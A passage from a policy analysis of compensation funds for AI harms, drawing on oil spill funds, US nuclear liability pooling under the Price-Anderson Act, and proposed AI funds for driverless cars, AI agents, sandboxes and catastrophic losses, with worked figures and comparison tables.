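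The fund can also handle large numbers of claims. After the small tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in February 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer had registered 40,842 claims by the end of 2025, mainly from the fishing sector, and had made payments on 36,873 of them (90 percent). By comparison, the American vaccine programme decides about 1,300 petitions a year.

Much of the difference comes from the type of injury. Thousands of fishers lose income in similar ways from the same event, so experts can study a fishery once and apply the results to many claims. After the Terranova spill, experts estimated how the oil had affected catches and local markets before assessors reviewed the claims. An AI fund might do the same when one faulty model causes similar losses for many people, though probably not for individual medical injuries.

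### When the money runs short

When claims exceed the money available, the international funds share the shortfall among all claimants. Total claims are uncertain early on, and paying the first claimants in full could leave too little for the rest. The funds therefore pay a cautious percentage of each claim at first and raise it as the total becomes clearer.

The tanker Erika broke up off the coast of France in December 1999. The fund was paying 60 percent of agreed losses when tax records from the tourist industry helped establish the size of many small claims. It then raised its payments to 80 percent, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments*, and later to 100 percent.

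Claimants did far worse after the Prestige sank in November 2002. The ship spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, polluting the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. An early estimate put Spain's losses at €303 million, but the director of the IOPC Funds thought that figure was very conservative and was unwilling to raise payments above 15 percent.

The caution proved justified, because Spain's Supreme Court eventually awarded €885 million for pollution damage, while the shipowner's insurer and the fund together had €171.5 million available. The court also awarded €554 million for moral and purely environmental damage, which the fund does not cover. IOPC Funds (2022) reports a final payment level of 15.22 percent in the Spanish proceedings, so a business with an agreed loss of €10,000 would receive €1,522. Dividing €171.5 million by €885 million gives 19.4 percent, and the fund's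 summary does not explain the difference. Some French claimants received 30 percent because their government agreed to be paid last. The Spanish court did not order the final distribution until November 2019, 17 years after the spill.

The court also held that the shipowner had lost its right to limit liability and that its insurer was liable up to the policy limit of $1 billion. But the insurer paid only €22.8 million into court, the amount of the shipowner's original liability limit. Removing a liability limit does not help victims much if they cannot collect the money.

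Governments created the Supplementary Fund after the Prestige spill. Its present ceiling is worth roughly €870 million, which would have covered nearly all the pollution damage the Spanish court recognised. Victims in the 89 countries that belong only to the 1992 Fund would still face the lower limit.

### The difficulty of recovering costs

The 1992 Fund has also tried to recover money from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the company that inspected the Prestige and certified its condition. A fund that pays a victim generally acquires only the rights the victim had, so it also inherits any weaknesses in the victim's case.

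Spain had already sued ABS in the United States and lost in 2012 because the court found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. The fund had to accept that this judgment also defeated its claim for the money it had paid in Spain. Of the €147.9 million it paid out in total, it is now seeking only €14.4 million, for its payments in France and Portugal.

Even a lawsuit by the fund may fail. In February 2025 a court in Bordeaux ruled that the fund had sued too late, because it had waited almost ten years and the 1992 liability treaty allows six. The fund has appealed, arguing that French law gives it ten years, according to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

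The American fund can recover its money more easily because it usually pursues the polluter itself, which is strictly liable. An AI fund would need a similarly clear right to recover from developers and the businesses that use their models. If it had to prove that an outside safety evaluator had been careless, it could face litigation like that over the Prestige oil spill, which has lasted more than two decades.

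### Did spills become less common?

ITOPF, a technical body that works mainly for shipowners and their insurers, counted about 25 tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes a year worldwide in the 1970s. The yearly average fell to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. The largest drop came before the American law of 1990, so that law cannot explain most of the decline.

Tanker spills in American waters also fell sharply after 1990, but the Oil Pollution Act changed many things at once. It raised liability limits and required companies to plan for spills. It also required new tankers to have double hulls, with a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. Single-hulled tankers had to leave American waters by 2015. International regulators adopted their own double-hull rules in 1992 and later required shipping companies to have safety management systems.

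Double hulls alone account for much of the decline in oil spilled. Using American accident data, Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) estimated in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. These reductions would occur with or without a compensation fund.

The lapses in the American tax provide a rough check on whether the levy makes companies more careful. Companies paid no tax from 1995 to 2006, and there was no obvious surge in tanker spills. That doesn't prove much, since the liability rules and the fund remained in force, but it fits the idea that a few cents a barrel has little effect on how carefully companies run their ships. Funds that cover leaking fuel tanks offer better evidence on how charges affect care.

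### Where the incentive to be careful comes from

The oil charges are a flat rate per tonne, so a refinery that hires only excellent tankers pays the same as one that hires the cheapest available. Any financial pressure on the shipowner has to come from its own liability, and the liability limit weakens that pressure.

Suppose a tanker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million spill, and its owner's liability limit is $100 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owner's expected bill is only $100,000. A precaution that costs $150,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the owner only $50,000, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it.

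The result changes if leaving out the precaution would break a safety rule and remove the owner's liability limit. The owner's expected bill would then be $500,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it. Spending $150,000 on the precaution would save $450,000, so the owner would have a clear financial reason to take it, provided that they had enough insurance or assets to pay for the larger spill.

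For AI, the oil spill model suggests a usage levy to ensure victims are paid, with separate liability for the company best able to prevent the harm. That company would need to prove in advance that it could pay, and would lose any liability limit if it broke specified safety rules. Shipping regulators can write such rules because they know a lot about hulls and navigation, but AI regulators have much less knowledge to draw on. Until they can specify which precautions a developer must take, a liability limit that depends on those precautions would be hard to enforce.

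## How does nuclear pooling share a loss too large for one company?

A serious reactor accident could cost far more than the company running the reactor could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of all large commercial reactors share the bill for an accident at any one of them. Most of the money would come from retrospective premiums, which are charged after an accident, much as the international oil funds bill refineries after a large spill. Unlike the refineries, which pay for accidents on other companies' ships, the companies billed under the nuclear scheme run the reactors themselves.

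### Where the money comes from

The limits below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Limit for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
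| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Further compensation | Congress decides | None set |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. Site insurance pays the first $500 million. Dividing the other $4.5 billion among 95 reactors gives $47.4 million each, so a company with ten reactors owes $474 million. Every reactor, including the one that had the accident, owes the same amount regardless of its safety record or how much electricity it sells, so the charge is per reactor rather than based on use.

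Published totals for the scheme differ because sources use different years and reactor counts, and some leave out the surcharge. For example, the American Nuclear Society gives about $16.1 billion, which is consistent with 94 operating reactors. The NRC also counts San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer operates but still belongs to the pool.

| Published total | Calculation that produces it |
|---|---|
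| $13.4 billion (2020) | 94 × $137.6 million + $450 million |
| $15.5 billion | 95 × $158.0 million + $500 million |
| $16.1 billion | 94 × $165.9 million + $500 million |
| $16.3 billion | 95 × $165.9 million + $500 million |

Reactor owners have promised nearly all of this money but would pay it only after an accident. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. Victims of a very large accident might wait much longer for compensation than they would with a fund that already held the money.

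Some owners might also fail to pay. Under the standard policy in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, the insurers pay out only the premiums they collect, plus a limited sum of their own. In 2020 that sum was at most $30 million for one accident, less than a quarter of the maximum bill for a single reactor.

If payments would use more than 15 percent of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for sharing the money. This gives people with complicated injuries some protection they would lack under the American oil fund, which pays claims in the order they are decided. If losses exceed the industry's limit, the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not say where the money would come from.

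### Channelling claims to the operator

The Act also lets an injured person take a claim to the operator without first working out which company made the mistake. This arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, works because the operator's insurance and the shared pool cover anyone who is legally liable for the accident, including the reactor's designer and its maintenance contractors. A similar rule for AI could let a patient claim from one company instead of suing the developer, the software firm and the hospital.

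Channelling also helps insurers. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, explains that each supplier would otherwise want its own policy. Insurers can put only so much money at risk on nuclear accidents, so policies for suppliers would leave less cover for operators. Since 1988, claims can be made only through a federal lawsuit, which replaces claims under state law, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020).

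The main international nuclear treaties place legal liability on the operator alone. In the United States, a supplier can still be legally liable, although the operator's cover pays. That cover may not reassure cautious investors. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, July 2026), quoting the Financial Times, described a dispute over Japanese funding for new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Japanese lenders feared being held liable for an accident in the US, and US officials had assured them only verbally that they would not be.

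Claimants may still have to prove fault. In 1966, Congress added something close to strict liability to the 1957 Act, but only for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the Act's term for a severe release of radiation. After such a release, operators must give up most of their legal defences, and claimants have to prove only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radioactive material caused it. For smaller accidents, state law determines whether they also have to prove fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, incorrectly describes the 1957 Act as imposing strict liability.

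### A government guarantee that shrank

In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The federal government promised another $500 million, and the Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's total liability to the combined $560 million. Reactor owners and their suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry without such a limit.

Operators paid the government an annual indemnity fee for this promise. The standard rate was $30 for each thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor was licensed to produce. The operator of a reactor licensed for 3 million kilowatts would pay $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That fee would match the expected cost only if the chance of a loss of the full $500 million was about 1 in 5,600 a year.

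Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that this fee could encourage care only by influencing the maximum power the operator chose when designing the plant. Once the plant was running, better training or maintenance would not reduce the fee. The argument seems right, and it applies equally to a flat levy on AI tokens.

Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, initially at $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those premiums could raise $400 million. Private insurance had by then grown to $160 million, so together they reached the original $560 million. The *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021) confirms that this effectively ended the government's guarantee for large reactors. In 2021 their operators were still paying an indemnity fee of at least $100 a year per reactor for cover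 they no longer had. A new AI fund could likewise have a state backstop that shrinks as the fund grows.

Congress passed the latest extension in 2024, which lets the NRC bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended an extension of ten years rather than 40, so that lawmakers could consider changes as reactor technology developed.

Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity do not join the pool, so a large plant made of small reactors can stay out of it. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in total. The plant would owe no retrospective premiums and need at most $74 million of liability insurance. The federal government would cover further damage up to the old limit of $560 million. An AI pool that exempted small models could create a similar gap if a developer combined several of them into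 one powerful product.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

The largest test of the scheme so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced money for food and lodging. Some evacuees returned what they had not spent. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

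Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. Site insurance covered all of it, so other reactor owners paid nothing. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The scheme paid evacuees' expenses very quickly but took much longer to resolve claims that the accident had caused illness or economic loss.

Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the claims and legal costs. Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the operator's own plant, and the NRC now requires separate insurance of at least $1.06 billion to stabilise and clean up each site.

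No American accident has yet triggered a retrospective premium. Arceneaux and colleagues count 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, for which the insurers paid about $522 million. About $371 million (71 percent) of that went on investigating and defending claims. The figures include some policies outside the Act, and the insurers argue that most of the large class actions had no legal basis. Still, claims remained expensive to resolve despite channelling, because lawyers could dispute whether radiation had caused an illness.

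### Fukushima and unlimited liability

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan placed no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, TEPCO, but the company could not finance the compensation alone. In May 2011 it accepted state support on terms that included cutting costs, undergoing an independent review of its management and setting no upper limit on its payments to victims.

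The Japanese government created an institution to finance the payments, funded by contributions from the country's power companies with nuclear plants and by government bonds worth 5 trillion yen, or about $60 billion. Japan built its shared pool and state backstop after the accident, while the United States had arranged its pool in advance. TEPCO still owed the money because its liability was unlimited, but state financing made payment possible.

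The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that estimate the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure of more than $200 billion, which also includes the cost of replacing power from idled reactors and harm to reputations.

The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors melted down at one American site, the industry's liability limit would be $47.8 billion, because owners would owe premiums for each meltdown. That is about half of the lower Fukushima estimate. Owners would owe up to $74.1 million a year for every reactor in the country. Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller companies, and those with several reactors, might be unable to pay more than about $50 million a year per reactor. The pool could therefore have trouble collecting premiums before it reached its legal limit.

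### Do shared bills make operators watch each other?

Pooling weakens each operator's own financial reason to prevent harm to the public, but gives every other operator a reason to care. Suppose a precaution at one reactor removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 billion accident. It prevents $1 million of expected harm a year. After the site insurance had paid, each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million, so the expected savings would be:

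| Who saves | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Owner of the safer reactor | $10,000 |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $940,000 |
| Site insurers | $50,000 |

If the precaution cost $200,000 a year, the reactor's owner would have little reason to buy it for the public's sake. The other owners would together gain far more than $200,000, but only $10,000 per reactor. That is too little for any one of them to inspect a competitor's plant, so they need an organisation to inspect it for them.

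American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells site insurance to the American nuclear industry, sends engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to the operators. It sets premiums mainly by a reactor's size and location, but also adjusts them for its operating record. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve for ten years. ANI then returns part of it based on the whole industry's claims, so every operator saves money when claims are low across the industry. In 2018 it refunded 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008.

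The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body. INPO inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

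The nuclear record shows that an industry can police itself effectively, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from the shared liability. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, about four years after Congress introduced retrospective premiums, so the premiums alone had not been enough. Operators also feared stricter regulation and a loss of public trust, and any of them could lose a very expensive plant in an accident. Trout, who later joined an AI insurance company, acknowledges that regulation and public trust played a role.

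### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics argue that the liability limit is a subsidy because nuclear companies neither pay for the worst accidents nor buy insurance against them. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money and that the scheme has cost taxpayers very little. That low cost doesn't settle whether the limit is a subsidy, because a guarantee against a rare disaster has value even in years when nobody uses it.

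One way to value the subsidy is to multiply the part of a loss above the $16.3 billion limit by the loss's annual probability. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the costliest accident at several plants from operators' licence renewal applications. The table applies this method to three of these estimates, and its last row is a hypothetical case based on the higher estimate for Fukushima.

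| Accident | Cost | Annual probability | Expected cost above the limit, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | $6.05 billion | 1 in 324,000 | $0 |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | $29.7 billion | 1 in 532,000 | $25,000 |
| Fermi 2, Michigan | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $292,000 |
| Fukushima-sized loss | $200 billion | 1 in 20,000 (assumed) | $9.2 million |

These results are rough, partly because the plant estimates are in 2019 dollars and cover only one type of accident at each reactor. But they show how reasonable people can disagree about whether the subsidy is trivial or enormous. At $9.2 million per reactor a year, the subsidy would total about $860 million across 94 reactors.

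The probability of an accident is especially uncertain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts insurers' estimate, 1 in 400 for each year a reactor runs, with an official estimate of 1 in 20,000. Using the insurers' estimate instead of the official one multiplies the estimated subsidy by 50.

The estimate also depends on whether it uses the expected loss or the price an insurer would charge, which includes a margin for risks that insurers cannot measure well. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22 percent of the amount covered. If an insurer covered the $40.5 billion above the limit at Fermi 2 at a tenth of that rate, the premium would be $8.9 million a year, about 30 times the expected loss in the table.

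The limit may also affect safety. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that an operator has little extra financial reason to prevent an enormous release of radiation rather than a large one, because it may owe the same amount for either. Trout defends a limit by arguing that bankruptcy already caps what any company can pay. If lawmakers set the limit well above a company's assets and require insurance, they can make more money available than unlimited liability would.

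That defence supports the industry's combined limit better than the limit on each operator. The whole industry can owe up to $16.3 billion, but the company that caused the accident owes at most $165.9 million in retrospective premiums for each reactor it owns. A large utility could probably pay much more. Price-Anderson could keep the same total for victims and charge the responsible operator a larger share, which would give operators a stronger reason to prevent accidents.

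### Why an AI pool would be harder to build

Nuclear pooling works in theory because 95 reactors can each pay a modest share, but AI has far fewer major companies to share a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, account for more than 80 percent of deployments. Split equally, a $15 billion loss would be $158 million for each of 95 reactors, but $5 billion for each of three AI companies. If the company at fault went bankrupt, the pool would lose a third of its contributions. However, an AI company would bear a third of the cost of its own accident, so pooling would weaken its incentive to be careful much less than it weakens a reactor owner's.

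AI losses may also be more closely connected than nuclear losses. An accident at one reactor does not damage the others, although Fukushima showed that it can reduce the whole industry's income by forcing other plants to shut down. One faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. Competing models might have the same fault if their developers used similar data or training methods. Customers and regulators might then stop using several companies' models just as those companies were billed for their share of the loss.

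The NRC can require reactor owners to show that they could pay a retrospective premium, and can make membership in the pool a condition of their licences. An AI pool would need similar power over developers, including those based abroad. Otherwise, careful companies might have to pay for an accident caused by a competitor that had never joined. The need for such power may be an obstacle to any proposal to share liability among AI firms.

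There is also no agreed maximum accident for AI. Nuclear engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains and how many people live nearby. Their damage estimates still range from $6 billion to $57 billion for the plants that Arceneaux and colleagues examined, and the damage from Fukushima may have been several times higher. Trout and colleagues list biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems among the extreme risks that would need special arrangements. Nobody has a comparable engineering model of the damage these could cause. Lawmakers could still set a limit for an AI pool, but they would have little basis for judging how often losses would exceed it.

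## Who has proposed such funds for AI?

Legal scholars and policy researchers have designed several compensation funds for AI. Most of these plans describe who should receive money in more detail than how to calculate the charge. The most detailed plans are for driverless cars, where it is easy to find a unit to charge for. Others would cover AI injuries more generally, use taxpayer money, or charge the industry after a disaster.

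### Funds for driverless cars

*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) proposes a US federal fund for people injured or killed by fully autonomous vehicles. The buyer and seller of each vehicle would split a tax to finance the fund, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would run it. The fund would not cover property damage, which car insurance already covers, or crashes involving cars that rely on a human driver to take over.

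A victim would have to apply to the fund first, then either accept its offer or sue the manufacturer, as in the vaccine injury programme on which the fund was modelled. Someone who accepted could still sue others who helped cause the crash, such as another driver. Pearl expected driverless cars to save many lives and feared that unpredictable lawsuits would delay them. The fund would also give courts time to adapt product liability law to software that drives.

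To estimate the tax, Pearl started with 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year in the United States and assumed that automation would prevent 94 percent of them. That should leave 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, but the published estimate uses half those numbers, so correcting the arithmetic roughly doubles the tax.

| | Published estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes per year | 1,050 | 2,100 |
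| Injuries per year | 72,000 | 144,000 |
| Cost, at $1.4 million per death and $7,000 per injury | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Tax per vehicle, if 7.4 million are sold a year | $270 | $530 |
| Tax per vehicle, if 2.5 million are sold a year | $800 | $1,580 |

The $7,000 figure also leaves out the most expensive injuries, because it is an average for mild and moderate ones. On the other hand, the calculation treats every car on the road as driverless, which would greatly overstate claims in the early years. Pearl stressed that the numbers were very rough. Even the highest recalculated tax would be only about 2 percent of the assumed price of a new vehicle.

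A more serious problem is that manufacturers with good and bad crash records would pay the same tax, while the fund protected them all from many lawsuits. Pearl would therefore protect only manufacturers that share safety data with NHTSA and fix the problems it identifies, for example by installing a security patch before a deadline. This could replace some of the lost pressure to be careful if NHTSA had enough expert staff to find the problems.

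A sales tax also doesn't depend on how much a vehicle is used. The tax would be the same for a family car and a driverless taxi even if the taxi covered ten times the distance, and a company that built and ran its own taxis might never make a taxable sale. In *Navigating the future*, a Brookings Institution article, Totaro and Raso (2025) suggest basing each manufacturer's contribution on the miles its automated vehicles drive. At 1 cent a mile (an assumed rate), a manufacturer would owe $100 for a car that drove 10,000 miles a year and $1,000 for a taxi that drove 100,000.

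Totaro and Raso share the worry that fear of liability could hold back a technology that would prevent far more deaths than it caused. They present their plan as a sketch and leave open how much the federal government should contribute and whether the fund should protect negligent manufacturers. They also acknowledge that courts would hear fewer cases and so might take longer to define reasonable care for an automated vehicle. That would hurt victims who stayed outside the fund, because they would still need a court to decide what the manufacturer should have done.

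New Zealand's national accident scheme is a precedent for usage-based funding. Vellinga (2024), in *Rethinking compensation in light of the development of AI*, explains that the scheme collects part of its money through a fuel tax, so people who drive more pay more. Fuel is only a rough measure of risk, but the government can collect the tax without tracking anyone's journeys.

### Funds for other AI injuries

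Vellinga, a legal researcher at the University of Groningen, also designed a fund for the European Union. It would cover injuries caused by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that puts a system on the market would pay into the fund. If that company is based outside the EU, its distributor would pay instead. Victims would not have to show that the system was defective. One assessor could decide simple claims using a list of covered injuries, and a panel of three would decide harder ones.

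The reasoning is that companies that profit from a risk and have some control over it should share its cost. Otherwise, an injured person could bear the cost of a technology that benefits everyone else. Vellinga suggests the fund might also recover money from anyone legally liable, which would preserve some incentive to prevent harm.

The fund would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, leaving property damage and purely financial losses to the courts. Vellinga aims for full compensation but defines damage as material losses, which would apparently exclude payments for pain and suffering. Vellinga gives no formula for contributions and calls for economic research on whether the fund would weaken prevention.

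The link to the AI Act may be the design's biggest weakness. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the injury would be of a type the fund covers, but the family would receive nothing unless the chatbot counted as high-risk. Lawmakers created the high-risk category to decide which systems need stricter safety rules, so it may be a poor guide to which victims need compensation.

Haykel's fund for AI agents would cover financial losses. It is meant to pay victims quickly and make developers' costs more predictable. Because little claims data exists, Haykel suggests starting with a pilot in a narrow area. For example, a pilot for financial agents could cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Operator's $31.43 egg purchase might fall below that minimum, but a $10,000 mistake probably would not.

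Haykel warns that if membership were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid paying for their riskier competitors, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose three developers have equal usage and expected annual claims of $2 million, $7 million and $9 million. A flat levy would charge each of them $6 million. The safest developer could save $4 million by leaving and paying its own claims. The other two would then owe $8 million each, so the second developer would also save money by leaving, and the fund would have only one member.

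Compulsory membership would stop developers from leaving, and a risk-rated levy would give them less reason to try. Haykel also considers combining a fund with lawsuits. One version would still let people with severe injuries sue, as they can in American states with no-fault car insurance. Another would have the fund pay first and then seek repayment from the company responsible, as the American oil spill fund does. A third would give developers some immunity from lawsuits only if they joined a fund and let outside auditors examine their systems.

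Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a narrower safety net, modelled on the guarantee schemes that help maintain trust in the financial system. Their AI guarantee schemes would pay when a lawsuit had little chance of success because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too expensive or complicated. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. Existing liability law, amended to take account of AI's benefits to society, would continue to handle other cases.

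They prefer this to strict liability for all AI harms, which they think would punish developers too heavily and discourage innovation. They also argue that strict liability avoids the problem of unforeseeable harm without solving it. Under a guarantee scheme, victims would know where to apply and developers would have a clearer idea of their potential costs.

However, somebody would have to decide which claims a court could not handle. A developer might insist that an injury was unforeseeable so that the scheme would pay, while the scheme's administrators insisted that the developer should have foreseen it. The victim could then be caught in the kind of argument the scheme was supposed to avoid. Bank deposit guarantees rarely face this difficulty, because a bank's records usually show how much it owes each customer. Administrators of an AI scheme could reduce the problem by paying the victim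 first and arguing with the developer afterwards.

### Asking taxpayers to pay

Some governments let companies test AI products in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some of the usual rules relaxed. In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran proposes that governments pay for injuries from these trials without requiring proof of fault. The scheme would run alongside strict liability for the companies involved.

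Companies in most sandboxes remain liable for harm to outsiders, and Utah's programme explicitly exempts the state from liability. But relaxing a rule can make negligence harder to prove. Suppose a regulator waives a testing requirement for a medical chatbot, and the chatbot then gives dangerous advice. An injured patient cannot argue that the company broke the testing rule, because the regulator had waived it.

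Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises such a trial shares responsibility for the risk. Public compensation could also make people trust the trials more and help small companies take part, especially in poorer countries. Claims would help regulators see which products were causing injuries. The paper leaves the institutional details to each country.

There were 28 national no-fault vaccine injury programmes in December 2019. Two years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, such programmes covered more than 130 countries. Tran sees this as a sign of growing recognition that they help manage widespread risks and sustain useful innovation. But the number of programmes is a poor measure of how well they treat claimants. The American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, for example, has rejected nearly all the claims it has decided.

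Tran also acknowledges that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI innovation. That weakens the case for a public subsidy to developers, but the case for helping people injured under relaxed rules would remain strong.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a later paper by the same author, raises perhaps the best objection to state-funded compensation, that taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. It allows an exception where the government is closely involved, as in a sandbox. The exception makes sense during a trial, but the 2025 proposal could also cover injuries from products that had left the sandbox for general sale. Taxpayers might then subsidize a profitable product for years, and companies might seek out countries with both relaxed rules and generous public compensation.

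The later paper considers cross-border injuries. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local courts may be able to hold the company liable, but it is unclear whether the American developer would owe anything. Victims in countries with weak courts or few insurers would find it especially hard to get compensation.

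*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests several principles but no specific institution. The principles include strict liability, pooled funds, a single company to receive claims, and international sharing of large losses. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability shows how layers of funding might fit together. It requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member countries jointly, or €1.5 billion in total.

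Politics would be the main obstacle. Countries disagreed over the nuclear treaties because some did not want to pay for accidents at other countries' reactors, and a country with almost no AI industry could object for the same reason. Rivalry between the United States and China would also make agreement harder, and unless both joined, the system would leave out many of the companies most able to cause a global loss.

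### Billing the industry after a disaster

Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, proposes that governments bill AI companies after harm occurs. The idea is based on a Vermont law that makes large fossil fuel companies pay towards the state's climate costs. The law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2024. Under an AI version, developers and large businesses that adopt AI would repay states for costs such as recovering from cyberattacks or retraining workers who had lost their jobs.

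Frazier argues that these companies could choose to release or adopt AI more slowly, so they should help pay if they go ahead despite known risks. But the plan lacks an essential feature of a compensation fund, because the money would reimburse governments and an injured person would have no direct claim to it.

Calculating each company's share would also be very hard. Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks and decides that AI caused 30 percent of the cost. A developer judged responsible for 40 percent of that portion would owe $12 million. If the state attributed only 10 percent of the cost to AI, the developer would owe $4 million. Companies would have good reason to challenge both percentages in court.

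Frazier calls fair and accurate apportionment a "big if", but suggests it may be easier than some people expect because a few companies dominate the market. But market share is weak evidence of responsibility. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas a popular AI model with strong safeguards might cause less harm than an obscure one without them.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) also proposes billing companies after harm occurs, but only for catastrophes. If one leading AI developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on US state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters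 in its models (the values a model learns in training) and its revenue from AI.

For example, suppose a developer causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. If three other developers account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the rest of the industry's estimated risk, they would owe $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion of the unpaid $30 billion.

Friedman wants to give developers a reason to watch one another. A company that slows down to work on safety may fall behind its rivals, and regulators struggle to keep up with the technology. If every company might have to pay for a rival's disaster, all would benefit from sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits. A shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025), adds that developers might insure one another through a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms do despite competing for clients.

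A company might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything. But that could destroy a company with valuable safety expertise, or let a less careful competitor acquire its technology. Its rivals could instead pay earlier and treat the payments as loans, although the responsible company would then have less to fear from causing a disaster.

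The formula for dividing the bill is a greater weakness, because computing power, parameter count and revenue mostly measure a company's size. If the developer that owed $9 billion had spent heavily on better safeguards, it would still owe the same share unless the spending changed one of those measures. The charge might therefore discourage growth without rewarding care. Adding safety tests or past incidents would improve the formula, but only if an outside body could measure them reliably.

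The plan would not make claims easier to prove either. Victims would first have to prove that the responsible company was liable, and Friedman accepts that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely found AI companies liable. Even the industry's combined resources might not be enough for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

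### How the designs compare

| Design | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Before or after harm | Flat or risk-rated | Harms covered | Can victims sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Vehicle buyers and sellers | Vehicles sold | Before | Flat | Death and injury | Yes, if they reject the fund's offer |
| Totaro and Raso | Manufacturers, perhaps with government | Possibly miles driven | Probably before | Flat per mile, if based on mileage | Death and injury | Yes, if they stay out of the fund |
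| Vellinga | AI providers or EU distributors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Physical and psychological injury from high-risk AI | Yes for property damage; unclear for injury |
| Haykel | AI industry | Not specified | Probably before | Not specified | Harm from AI agents, including financial loss | Depends on the version |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI industry, at least in part | Depends on the scheme's goals | Either | Could be risk-rated | Harm that lawsuits cannot readily reach | Yes |
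| Tran | Taxpayers | No industry charge | Not specified | Neither | Harm linked to sandboxes | Yes |
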